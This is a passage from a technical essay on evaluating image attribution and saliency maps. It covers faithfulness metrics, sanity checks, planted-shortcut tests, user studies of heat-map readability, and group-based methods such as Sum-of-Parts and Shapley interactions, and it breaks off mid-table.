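A model that is never confident also gets a low deletion score. In an ImageNet comparison by You and colleagues, XDNN had the second-best deletion score of 15 methods, 0.210, although it misclassified 87% of the images. Its insertion score was the lowest, at 0.251, so its output was probably low to begin with. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that the curves of differently calibrated models can't be compared directly, so it normalises the areas under them.

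The two scores can also rank maps of the same model in opposite orders. In the aquarium from the previous section, one fish is enough for an output of 0.6 and the bowl adds 0.3. Ranking a fish first and the bowl second gives an insertion score of 0.71 and a deletion score of 0.64. Ranking the bowl first gives 0.64 and 0.56. The fish-first map has the better insertion score because one fish alone raises the output more than the bowl alone, but the bowl-first map has the better deletion score because removing one fish leaves the output unchanged.

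Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals occur between infidelity and two measures like these, one that keeps only the selected features and one that removes them. They conclude that the choice of measure has to follow from what the explanation is used to claim. Insertion is the relevant score for a claim that a region is enough for the label, and deletion is the relevant score for a claim that the model can't do without that region.

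According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), insertion, deletion and two other removal tests often rank methods differently, and a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can beat the best methods on existing measures. I would therefore count it as evidence against a map if it scores worse than random orders, but I would treat a narrow win over another method as almost no evidence for it.

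### Randomising the weights

A more basic check is whether the map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. After each step they made the map again and compared it with the original. Random weights contain no learned information about birds, so the map for a bird photograph should change completely.

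Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the model's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

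With the signs removed, the Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed when the signs were kept. Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. That difference comes from the picture, so the picture's structure remains visible even when random weights scramble the gradients.

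In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The Integrated Gradients maps changed, particularly in sign, but still showed the input's shape clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them.

LIME and Kernel SHAP should pass this check easily, since their scores come only from the model's outputs. But they could appear to fail if the maps are compared carelessly. The superpixel borders depend on the image, so they stay the same whatever the weights. A random network's output may also barely change between masked copies, which makes every score tiny. A program that stretches these scores over the full colour range will still draw a vivid map, so the comparison should use the raw scores.

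A map can pass this check and still be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these pictures, and it highlighted the relevant object. Its original failure may therefore have been partly due to the pictures used. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a map has little else to mark, whether the network is trained or random. The check can rule out methods that ignore the model, but it is a poor way to rank the rest.

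### A grid with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network, but researchers can build a network for which part of the correct map is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classification head. The output for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any nonzero score they receive in a map of that output is an error.

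The same class also appears in both the top-left and bottom-right cells. If that class is dog, a method that marks everything resembling a dog, whether or not the network used it, will mark both cells. The localisation score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

Gradient methods were necessarily almost perfect, because a disconnected pixel has zero gradient. Occlusion, which slides a small patch over the image and records the change in output, also did well. Grad-CAM marked both dogs. It gives each feature map a single weight, so it can't distinguish the dog that influenced the output from the one that didn't.

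RISE, with 1,000 random masks, located the right cell well for about half of the images and gave noisy maps for the rest. Some irrelevant pixels get higher scores because they happen to be visible in masked copies that also show the dog's head. LIME's regression adjusts for which other regions are visible, so this should affect it less, but Rao and colleagues didn't test it. Such a test could measure the sampling noise directly from the scores in the disconnected cells.

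The test can't show whether the scores inside the correct cell are right, and it can make a method look better than it is. When Rao and colleagues used an ordinary network that processed the whole grid together, the input-level gradient methods put positive scores outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. Some of those scores may have been faithful, because the network could use all four photographs. The test disconnects the photographs to remove this uncertainty.

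### Planting a known cue

The most demanding check is to train a network that relies on a known shortcut and see whether the map finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. As the shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only.

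Adding a cue doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so they tested this first. They took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for each cue.

Next, they compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Here are the results for the tag in the dog photographs:

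| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, and plain gradients marked it slightly more clearly. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, for example 0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients. From the left-hand column alone, the methods would seem to have succeeded, so a planted-cue test needs a control network that ignores the cue. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the network relied on it.

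Yilun Zhou and colleagues (not the team behind O-Shap) had already run a similar test. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou's team also found attribution methods ineffective for cues that people can't see.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tried 16 methods from the software library Captum on a network trained to respond to a hidden trigger. They measured the average distance between each map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently did better than a blank map. This comparison can understate how useful a map is, because a blank map has a low error when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 2% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.02. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.05 has a higher error, 0.049, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger.

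*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied the same idea by planting a patch in training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then pasting it onto pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the map's top 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. This is better evidence than a single bright patch because the map changed with how strongly the network relied on the cue.

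*Learn to Rank* (2026) shows that a fast explainer, a network trained to predict maps, can miss a shortcut that the model learns after the explainer is trained. A vision transformer was fine-tuned with a white circle in every picture of sunglasses, but its explainer had been trained on the original transformer. The explainer's first map highlighted ordinary features of the class instead of the circle. The map shifted to the circle only as it was refined against the new model, over up to five rounds.

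### The watermark and lightness study

A planted cue is usually easy to see, so a method may mark it because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to separate this effect from what the network had learned. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the label. The third version had no watermarks.

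They trained small convolutional networks on each version. The networks trained on confounded data used the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

Every test image then came in two copies, with and without the watermark. For each, Clark and colleagues computed

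RIW = (mean absolute score per watermark pixel) / (mean absolute score per pixel in the whole image)

They used Integrated Gradients and four other gradient or propagation methods, along with an edge filter that never sees the network. For cat pictures with the watermark, the averages included:

| Trained on | Integrated Gradients | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 1.89 | 1.79 |
| Balanced images | 1.72 | 1.79 |
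| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.79 |

The watermark received its highest scores from networks trained on images without watermarks. Across all five methods, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW. Whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

To test whether edges or brightness attracted the scores, they reversed the number coding so that dark pixels had high values, leaving the pictures and their edges unchanged. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients, the watermark now mostly lowered the scores in its area instead of raising them. The other two still gave it higher scores, which suggests that they respond more to edges. The baseline is a likely cause of the change for Integrated Gradients. A baseline of zero means black under normal coding and white under reversed coding, and a pale watermark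 is far from black but close to white.

The lightness study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The confounded version darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs, while the balanced version made both changes equally often in each class. Four of the five methods scored the lightness channel higher in brighter pictures, whichever version the network was trained on. The fifth, Deconvolution, scored it higher in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only when lightness had predicted the label in training.

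Clark and colleagues conclude that these attributions mostly reflect the test image and not the model. Their evidence is strong for the maps they examined, but they removed the signs from all scores. In 2018, unsigned Integrated Gradients scores also stayed similar when the model's weights were randomized, while signed scores did not. Signed maps might have better separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

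A high score on an uninformative watermark may also be faithful to the model. A watermark may disrupt the output of a network that has never seen one, and a network trained on balanced data may use the watermark's pixels to correct for the damage to the picture underneath. The study doesn't cover LIME or superpixels either. A method that covers the watermark and measures the change in output is more likely to tell these networks apart, although the choice of fill causes its own problems.

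### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

In most of these tests, the experimenters knew what the cue was and where to look, as does a developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the tag, for the class the tag would lead the model to predict. But the developer can test the suspicion without a map, by adding the tag to images from other classes and counting how many predictions change.

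Developers who don't suspect a tag need a map more, but there is weaker evidence that maps help them. If none of the images they examine contains the tag, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from spurious and normal networks on clean images, and concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning. Their results are less clear than this conclusion suggests, because the maps did differ on the hand X-rays. Three of the four methods had similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show that a tag caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

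Looking at many maps together is more promising than inspecting them one by one. SpRAy, a 2019 method, groups the maps of many images by similarity, and a person then inspects the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy as a way to reveal the different strategies a model has learned. If the maps in one group of horse pictures are bright only in a corner, that corner is worth checking. The best-known discovery of this kind was a photographer's watermark on horse pictures. Clark and colleagues' results raise the possibility that the maps marked the watermark because it was conspicuous, though the classifier may still have used it.

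Newer audits automate more of the work but require more information at the start, including which attribute to investigate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for image areas whose rank in the maps is linked to a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. This can help find cues that people can't see but a network may be able to detect in a chest X-ray. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts such areas into recurring patterns. Both methods can locate an unknown cue for a suspected attribute, but they can't identify an attribute that nobody has thought of.

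Test accuracy often doesn't reveal a shortcut either, because the test images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Testing on images from a different source, such as another hospital, is more likely to reveal it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the fall from 0.92 to 0.79 showed that something was wrong before anyone drew a map. The developer can then look for the cue in the newly misclassified images, since the drop alone doesn't identify it.

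## Checking whether people can use the map

The tests so far compare a map with the model. A map can pass all of them and still mislead readers, who usually see only some of the scores and may misunderstand what the colours mean. Testing whether people can read a map requires human participants, but some of the problem comes from the display itself, and we can calculate that part without participants.

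### What a readable map leaves out

In a constructed example, an image has 50 regions and the model really is a sum. Its output is 0.20 for the empty image and 0.80 for the full one, so the scores add up to 0.60:

| Regions | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 strongest in favour | 0.13, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 | +0.43 |
| 35 others in favour | 0.01 each | +0.35 |
| 1 strongly against | −0.09 | −0.09 |
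| 9 weakly against | −0.01 each | −0.09 |

Fifty numbers are a lot to take in, so the developer shows only the five highest, as LIME usually does. These add up to 0.43, so the map leaves out 0.17, or 28% of the total. That percentage understates how much is missing, because the omitted scores partly cancel. The positive ones add up to 0.35 and the negative ones to −0.18, so the map omits 55% of the total absolute score.

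The map also doesn't show evidence against the label. Covering the region that scores −0.09 would raise the output from 0.80 to 0.89, the third-largest effect in the picture, but the reader can't tell this region from one with no effect.

Other ways of simplifying a map have similar drawbacks. Smoothing replaces each score with an average over its surroundings. If the −0.09 region lies between the regions that score 0.10 and 0.08, its smoothed score is +0.03, and the strongest evidence against the label now looks like evidence for it. Using fewer regions can have the same effect. Merging the −0.09 region with the 0.10 region leaves one region with a score of 0.01.

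Thresholding at half the highest score keeps four regions. If the map shows them all in the same colour, the region at 0.07 looks as important as the one at 0.13. The cutoff is also relative to the highest score, so an image whose best region scores 0.01 gets an equally bold map.

The developer can avoid some of this loss without making the map harder to read. Suppose the developer picks the five scores with the largest absolute values, so that −0.09 replaces 0.05. If each region is visible in half of the masked copies and we refit the constant, R² rises from 0.77 to 0.87, and the map still shows only five regions. A line under the map could add that the other 45 regions contribute +0.40 and −0.09. The developer has to trade faithfulness for readability only after making such easy improvements.

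### Liking, trusting and predicting

User studies of heat maps use terms such as "interpretability" and "usefulness" for different measurements. Some studies measure whether people like a map. Others measure whether the map makes people trust the model more, which is desirable only if the model is trustworthy. Others test whether people can predict what the model will do, which comes closest to testing whether they understand the model.

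*Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person estimates the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes the input to get a different output. A forward estimate can match the explanation without matching the model. In the 50-region example, someone who adds the five displayed scores to the empty output gets 0.63, which is a correct reading of the map, but the model's output is 0.80.

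A map that does well on one measure may not do well on the others. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kares and colleagues compared three heat-map methods on ImageNet, using people's own ratings, objective tests of understanding, and computed scores such as faithfulness. Which method came out best depended on the kind of evaluation.

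### Preference and trust in two 2026 studies

Rashid and colleagues tested whether people preferred the maps from ShapBPT, their method of splitting an image along its colours. They recruited 20 graduate students who knew machine learning but weren't specialists in explanation. Each student saw a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench, with four unlabelled maps per picture, and ranked the maps from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction. The 80 rankings came out as follows:

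| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer (rectangles) | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles is convincing (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) are not significant at the usual 5% level. The study used only four pictures, and LIME ran with 200 regions, which tends to make its maps flat. The students said they liked ShapBPT's maps for being crisp and free of noise, but a crisp map of the wrong region would have the same appeal.

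Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked about trust as well. Their 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated plain gradient maps for 20 small images of clothing, animals and vehicles. Every image came with three maps from three different networks. One network had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The last combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Participants didn't know which network a map came from, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

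| Network | "Sufficient information to understand" | "I trust the classification" | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

When they saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the blurred network as the easiest to understand.

Trust ratings rose by more than a point while the network's accuracy on normal images fell by ten percentage points. The higher trust isn't necessarily mistaken, because accuracy on adversarially altered images rose from 4.8% to 53.9%, but participants couldn't have learned either figure from the maps. Measured faithfulness hardly changed, even though the ratings improved a lot. On a removal test of faithfulness, the blurred network's maps scored 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network's scored 0.20. On the clothing images, the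 scores were 0.23 and 0.22.

The blurring also happened inside the network during training, so participants were comparing three models. The study didn't test smoothing the finished map of a single model, which is what happens in the constructed example. One participant praised the blurred network's maps because they matched the object better, but that isn't evidence that they described the model accurately.

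### Tests of prediction from 2020 to 2022

Older studies had already asked people to do something with an explanation, and the results were mostly discouraging.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave 796 people ten choices between two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made the second less accurate in New York. Participants saw a bar chart of feature scores for each model and had to say which would do better. Some unknowingly got a placebo chart of random scores.

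Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% with the placebo. On one version of the data, the placebo figure reached 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants ignored the bars and picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which would have been right in six of ten cases. Without the placebo, researchers might have attributed this accuracy to the bars.

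They also varied the number of features in the chart from 1 to 19 and found no detectable effect. An earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predict a model's outputs better when it uses fewer features. Both results may be right because the tasks differ, but together they make it risky to assume that a shorter list is always more useful. The experiments used tables of data, so the results may not carry over to heat maps.

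*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested heat maps in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The explanations seem to have made even wrong predictions look plausible.

In a harder task, participants saw four maps of one picture, each explaining a different class, without class names so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. They had to pick the map for the correct class and the map for the class the model had predicted, with a 25% chance of guessing each one correctly.

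| Map and question | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM, model's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, correct class | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, model's prediction | 50.4% | 30.0% |

The BagNet results are the most relevant to additive explanations. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of the picture for each class, adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest sum. Its heat map shows those scores, so it is faithful by construction. To find the model's prediction, participants only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. They managed this half the time when the model was right, and did barely better than guessing when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think the maps of the top classes look too similar. People are poor at adding up colours by eye, so even a completely faithful sum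 can be unreadable.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained numerical ratings to vague qualities. The objection is fair for HIVE's ratings, but not for the choice among four maps, which has a right answer.

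In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues trained people to predict an image classifier's output. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. A control group given maps of whatever stood out visually, made without the classifier, predicted worse than a group given no explanations.

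Baer and colleagues report that Colin's team found no clear link across several image tasks between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model's behavior. On some datasets, people made worse predictions with the more faithful maps. The methods' maps also differed in complexity, so faithfulness may not have caused this apparent trade-off.

### Prediction with maps of known accuracy

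Baer and colleagues removed that problem in March 2026 by making the maps themselves and controlling how wrong they were. They used wiggly curves instead of images so that participants couldn't rely on recognising objects. A simulated AI classified the curves by a simple rule. Each curve had a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) somewhere among random ups and downs of similar size, and a heat map marked where to look. For some participants, the researchers shifted the marked stretch so that it overlapped the true one by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

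The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing gives 50%:

| Overlap with the true location | Mean accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, the benefit had nearly disappeared, although the map still covered most of the peak or valley. Between 100% and 85% overlap, the benefit may have dropped by as much as 15 percentage points or not at all, so these results don't show that small errors are harmless.

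In the top row, even with a perfect map and a one-step rule, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and many of the others stayed near chance. The map showed which region the AI used, but people had to work out which feature of that region mattered. A heat map on a skin lesion likewise doesn't show whether the colour or the size mattered.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. At 70% overlap, where most were nearly guessing, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and even then the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. A developer who relies on a satisfaction survey would therefore get the least reliable answers about the worst maps. It is uncertain how far these results apply to photographs, because real attribution methods make messier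 errors than a shifted highlight.

For photographs, the user study in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) separates prediction from rating. It recruited 200 people from 21 countries and used 50 pictures, each with two or more objects. Participants looked at a heat map and named the class the model was focusing on. They then learned the intended answer and rated how well the map conveyed it. Knowing the answer may make a map seem clearer than it was. The naming task also favours maps that mark a nameable object, even when the model relies on the background.

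### The question the reader had in mind

People can also misread a map by using it to answer a question it wasn't made for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts readers' questions in two ways. A reader may want to know "why a husky?" or "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and may be asking about a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dogs. Fur texture may explain why the model predicted one breed rather than another but be irrelevant to why it predicted a dog.

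Ordinary heat maps answer "why this class?", and that answer can point to the wrong place. Here is a constructed example with a photograph of a sports car. The numbers are Shapley values for the network's class scores, before it turns them into probabilities:

| Region | For "sports car" | For "convertible" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Bonnet | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
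| Roof | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.0 |

The standard map for "sports car" is brightest on the wheels and dimmest on the roof. However, the wheels support "sports car" and "convertible" almost equally, and the roof accounts for nearly all of the difference between their scores. A reader using the map to understand why the model didn't predict "convertible" would wrongly credit the wheels. Because Shapley values are linear, the last column is the correct attribution for the gap between the two scores. Computing it requires no extra model runs if the masked copies have already gone through the network, since each run returns the scores for every class.

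Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, to comparisons between two classes. To test a map, they remove the regions it marks as separating the two classes and measure how the gap between their probabilities changes. They point out that insertion and deletion can't check this because they follow only one class. Their experiments involve models and not people, so they don't measure how often readers confuse the questions. HIVE offers some indirect evidence, because its participants had to choose between classes and found the maps hard to tell apart. The easiest remedy is to write the question above the map.

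### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

A short, readable summary can't fully describe every possible model. An input divided into 50 regions has about 10¹⁵ masked copies, and a model could give a different output for each, so a few numbers can't determine all the outputs. This argument is weaker for trained models, which may follow simpler rules.

Tests with people also provide some evidence for this position. One of the models HIVE tested was ProtoTree, which classifies images through a tree of comparisons with stored image patches. The whole tree is the faithful explanation, but it has 511 decision points and up to ten steps per image, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants only the last two decisions. Participants still picked the right class only 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

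The other position is that the problem lies in the units. If the regions don't match what the model uses, even a simple explanation needs many scores. In the aquarium from earlier, the scores of 0.2 for each of the three goldfish and 0.3 for the bowl add up to the wrong output for most masked copies. If we treat the three fish as one region, scores of 0.6 for the fish and 0.3 for the bowl match the output for every copy that can still occur. The explanation is now shorter and fits better. It still omits that one fish would have been enough, so the first position isn't refuted, but the omission is now much less harmful.

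Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. ShapBPT's regions and Knab and colleagues' object outlines both beat more conventional regions on some tests against the model's behaviour, and people preferred the resulting maps. However, the maps in ShapBPT's preference study came from ResNet50 on ImageNet, the main case where ShapBPT showed no advantage over rectangles. For both methods, the human studies measured only preference. The grouped scores of You et al. apply the same idea inside the model, which raises the separate question of how much accuracy is lost.

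ProtoTree complicates this second position. Its image patches are the units the model uses, but they didn't help people, because people judged similarity differently from the model. The correlation between their similarity ratings and the model's was 0.06. Units have to match what the model uses and also be recognisable to a person, and a given network may not have any such units.

Some loss seems unavoidable in general, but the loss in current heat maps seems larger than it needs to be. Measuring the benefit of better units would require explaining one model with different kinds of regions, showing the same number of regions each time, and testing how well people predict the model. None of the studies above did this. Baer and colleagues' results suggest the benefit may be modest, since their perfect maps highlighted a single, correct region and more than half of the participants still fell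 short of 80%.

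## Scoring groups, interactions and sufficient subsets

In the aquarium example, treating the three goldfish as one region made the explanation shorter and more accurate, but someone had to know that the fish belonged together. A network can learn such groups from data. Other methods measure how much two regions affect each other, or search for a few regions that are enough on their own to produce the label. All of these approaches still point to parts of the picture, but they don't give each part a single score of its own.

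### Sum-of-Parts

After deriving their lower bounds for single-region scores, You and colleagues built Sum-of-Parts, a classifier that predicts from groups of image patches. It adds two trained modules to an existing classifier, the backbone, and makes a prediction in four steps:

1. The group generator takes in the whole image and scores the patches. It forms up to 20 groups, each containing its 20% highest-scoring patches. Groups can overlap.
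2. The backbone runs once per group, on a masked copy in which everything outside the group is black.
3. The group selector gives each group a weight. Many weights are exactly zero, and the rest add up to 1.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the backbone's outputs:

f(x) = c₁h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + c_m h(g_m ⊙ x)

Here gᵢ is the mask of group i, h is the backbone's score for the class, and cᵢ is the group's weight. In a constructed example, the backbone scores "goldfinch" at 6 for a group covering the head and wing, and at 4 for a group covering the tail and a branch. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 4.2 + 1.2 = 5.4. The two contributions sum exactly to the prediction because the model predicts by adding them.

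The backbone stays frozen during training. The generator and selector learn from the image labels alone, so nobody has to mark groups by hand. The 20% cutoff would normally block the gradient, so You and colleagues multiply each group's output by the attention on its chosen patches minus the attention on the other patches.

### The zero-error theorem

You et al. justify using groups with a theorem. If the model's output is a polynomial with m terms, each multiplying together a different set of regions, then m group scores are enough to make the insertion and deletion errors zero for every masked copy. A group's score counts only while all of its regions are visible.

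In the earlier bird example, giving the groups {wing, head} and {head, tail} a score of 1 each reproduces all eight outputs, whereas single-region scores leave a total error of at least 2.

The groups have to match the model's terms, with one group for each term. With five regions, the "all" model is the single term z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅, so it needs one group. The "any" model is 1 − (1 − z₁)…(1 − z₅), which expands into 31 terms, one for every nonempty set of regions. It needs 31 groups, scored +1 if they contain an odd number of regions and −1 if they contain an even number. With ten regions, it needs 1,023. Groups can therefore describe regions that work together compactly, but far more of them are needed to describe regions that duplicate each other.

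The theorem shows that suitable groups exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Every learned group covers 20% of the patches, so if the model relies on a head that fills 3% of the picture, any group that contains the head will include a lot of other material.

### A new and less accurate model

You et al. tested Sum-of-Parts on ImageNet-S with a vision transformer as the backbone. For comparison, they turned SHAP and LIME into classifiers by having the backbone predict from only the 20% of patches that each method ranked highest. They also tested BagNet, the patch-adding network from the HIVE study.

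| Classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Backbone on the full image | 0.097 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 |
| SHAP's top 20% of patches | 0.306 |
| LIME's top 20% of patches | 0.327 |
| BagNet | 0.501 |

Sum-of-Parts beat the other explainable classifiers, but it made almost three times as many errors as its backbone. SHAP and LIME did only slightly worse than the learned groups, even though they needed no training and had only 20 model runs per image, which is very few for estimating a separate score for every patch. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for learned groups.

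The error rate was six percentage points higher with two groups than with five, and using more than five made little difference. Using five groups also requires only a quarter of the model runs.

Since the generator sees the whole image, it could encode the label in the shape of the groups, for example by always choosing the top left corner for goldfish. The groups' contributions would then explain very little. To test this, You et al. trained another network to predict the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, which is chance level, compared with 13.4% for masks from one gradient method. This suggests that the masks don't encode the label, but the test didn't cover the selector's weights.

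Sum-of-Parts explains its own predictions exactly, but it doesn't explain the original classifier's predictions. The error rates imply that the original classifier is right and Sum-of-Parts is wrong on at least 17% of the images. Somebody who has to account for the original classifier's past decisions therefore can't use Sum-of-Parts.

The replacement matters less when the question is about the data. You et al. worked with cosmologists on simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which networks estimate quantities such as its average density. Large empty areas contributed 50.7% to the density estimates and dense clusters 34.0%. However, these percentages come from a model that is less accurate than the backbone, with a mean squared error of 0.025 compared with 0.009.

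### BagNet, an earlier design

BagNet avoids having to choose groups by fixing them in advance. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed a ResNet-50 so that it classifies an image from small local patches and ignores their arrangement. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the model's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

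In BagNet, pixels can interact only within the same patch. If a bird's head and tail swapped places, the output would change only through the patches that cross the cuts. BagNet's accuracy is still high enough to be good evidence that a sum over patches can classify many photographs. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks may outperform older patch-based classifiers mostly because they are better fine-tuned, and less because they decide differently. But BagNet's success doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 also adds up patches.

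### Measuring an interaction

An ordinary network can stay as it is if we measure the joint effects of its regions. For two regions with nothing else visible, the interaction is

I(1, 2) = f(1 and 2) − f(1) − f(2) + f(none)

In an earlier two-region example, the output was 0.1 for the empty image, 0.4 with region 1, 0.9 with region 2 and 0.6 with both. The interaction is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.6. Alone, region 1 adds 0.3 and region 2 adds 0.8, but together they add only 0.5. The Shapley values split the interaction equally, giving region 1 a score of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and region 2 a score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Region 1 therefore scores zero even though it affects the output, because its positive effect alone cancels its half of the negative interaction.

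For a larger set T, the corresponding quantity is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) f(S), summed over every subset S of T

A set's dividend is what remains of its effect after subtracting the effects of all smaller sets inside it. The group scores in the zero-error theorem are these dividends. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set. In their example, three players jointly create a value of 2 and two others jointly create 1, so the Shapley values are 0.67 for each of the three and 0.5 for each of the two. If these players were regions and a map showed only the top three, the second group would be missing.

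### The same pair in different contexts

The interaction of two regions can change when other regions are visible. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for every context S, meaning the set of other visible regions:

Δ(i, j, S) = f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

They average Δ over all contexts of the same size, and then over the sizes. The result is the Shapley interaction index. For any pair of regions in the constructed "all", "any" and "three" models, this gives:

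| Model | No other region visible | 1 visible | 2 visible | 3 visible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
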